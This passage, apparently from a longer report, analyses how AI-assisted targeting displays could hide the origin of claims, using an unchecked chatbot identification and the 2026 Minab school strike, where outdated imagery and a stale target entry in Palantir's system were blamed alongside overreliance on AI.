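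The chatbot is unnamed, and nothing in these accounts connects it to MSS, but a target card could hide the origin of a claim in the same way. If a language model summarizes a hundred detections and an analyst pastes the summary into the card, the next officer sees the analyst's name beside the model's conclusion.

Shostack, a security specialist, suggests a checklist with questions such as whether the analyst has checked the key facts. This might lead a commander to ask which parts of a report came from AI. That question is probably the better of the two for a display, because it has a factual answer that software can record. But a general notice that AI helped with a report would soon appear on nearly every report, and officers would stop reading it. A note beside the particular claim, such as "cargo identified by chatbot, not checked against manifest", would show the reader which claim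 to check.

The officials caught the mistake, which counts in favor of review before action. The accounts don't explain why they looked again. If a routine check found the error, it would probably find the next one too, but if somebody had a hunch, the military was lucky and might miss a similar error in the future.

### What the screen showed at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The headline overstates the finding, because the summary lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts along with overreliance on AI.

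The US had classified the building years earlier as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. That tool had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery and did not update the entry.

The wrong category came from a database where people had entered it, not from a classifier, but MSS may have made the mistake harder to catch. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reporting, describes staff at US Central Command who expected MSS to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on potential targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

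The staff's expectation was plausible. Palantir's 2023 brochure for its target board advertised a warning when intelligence gets old. But if the warning counts from the last review of the entry, even a careless review resets the clock, and a target can look up to date while the photograph behind it is seven years old.

These accounts of the inquiry don't describe what the staff saw. If the card showed the date of the imagery, people overlooked it, and the remedy is partly training or a more prominent warning. If the card showed only the category "naval facility", it left out a fact they needed. No display could have shown the 2019 note unless someone had connected the two systems. The Decoder reports a proposal that might have helped in any of these cases, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would send any conflict to a person.

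The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late September. Palantir's target board can log changes to a target, so investigators may be able to reconstruct the card as it looked on the morning of the attack, including any date or warning on it.
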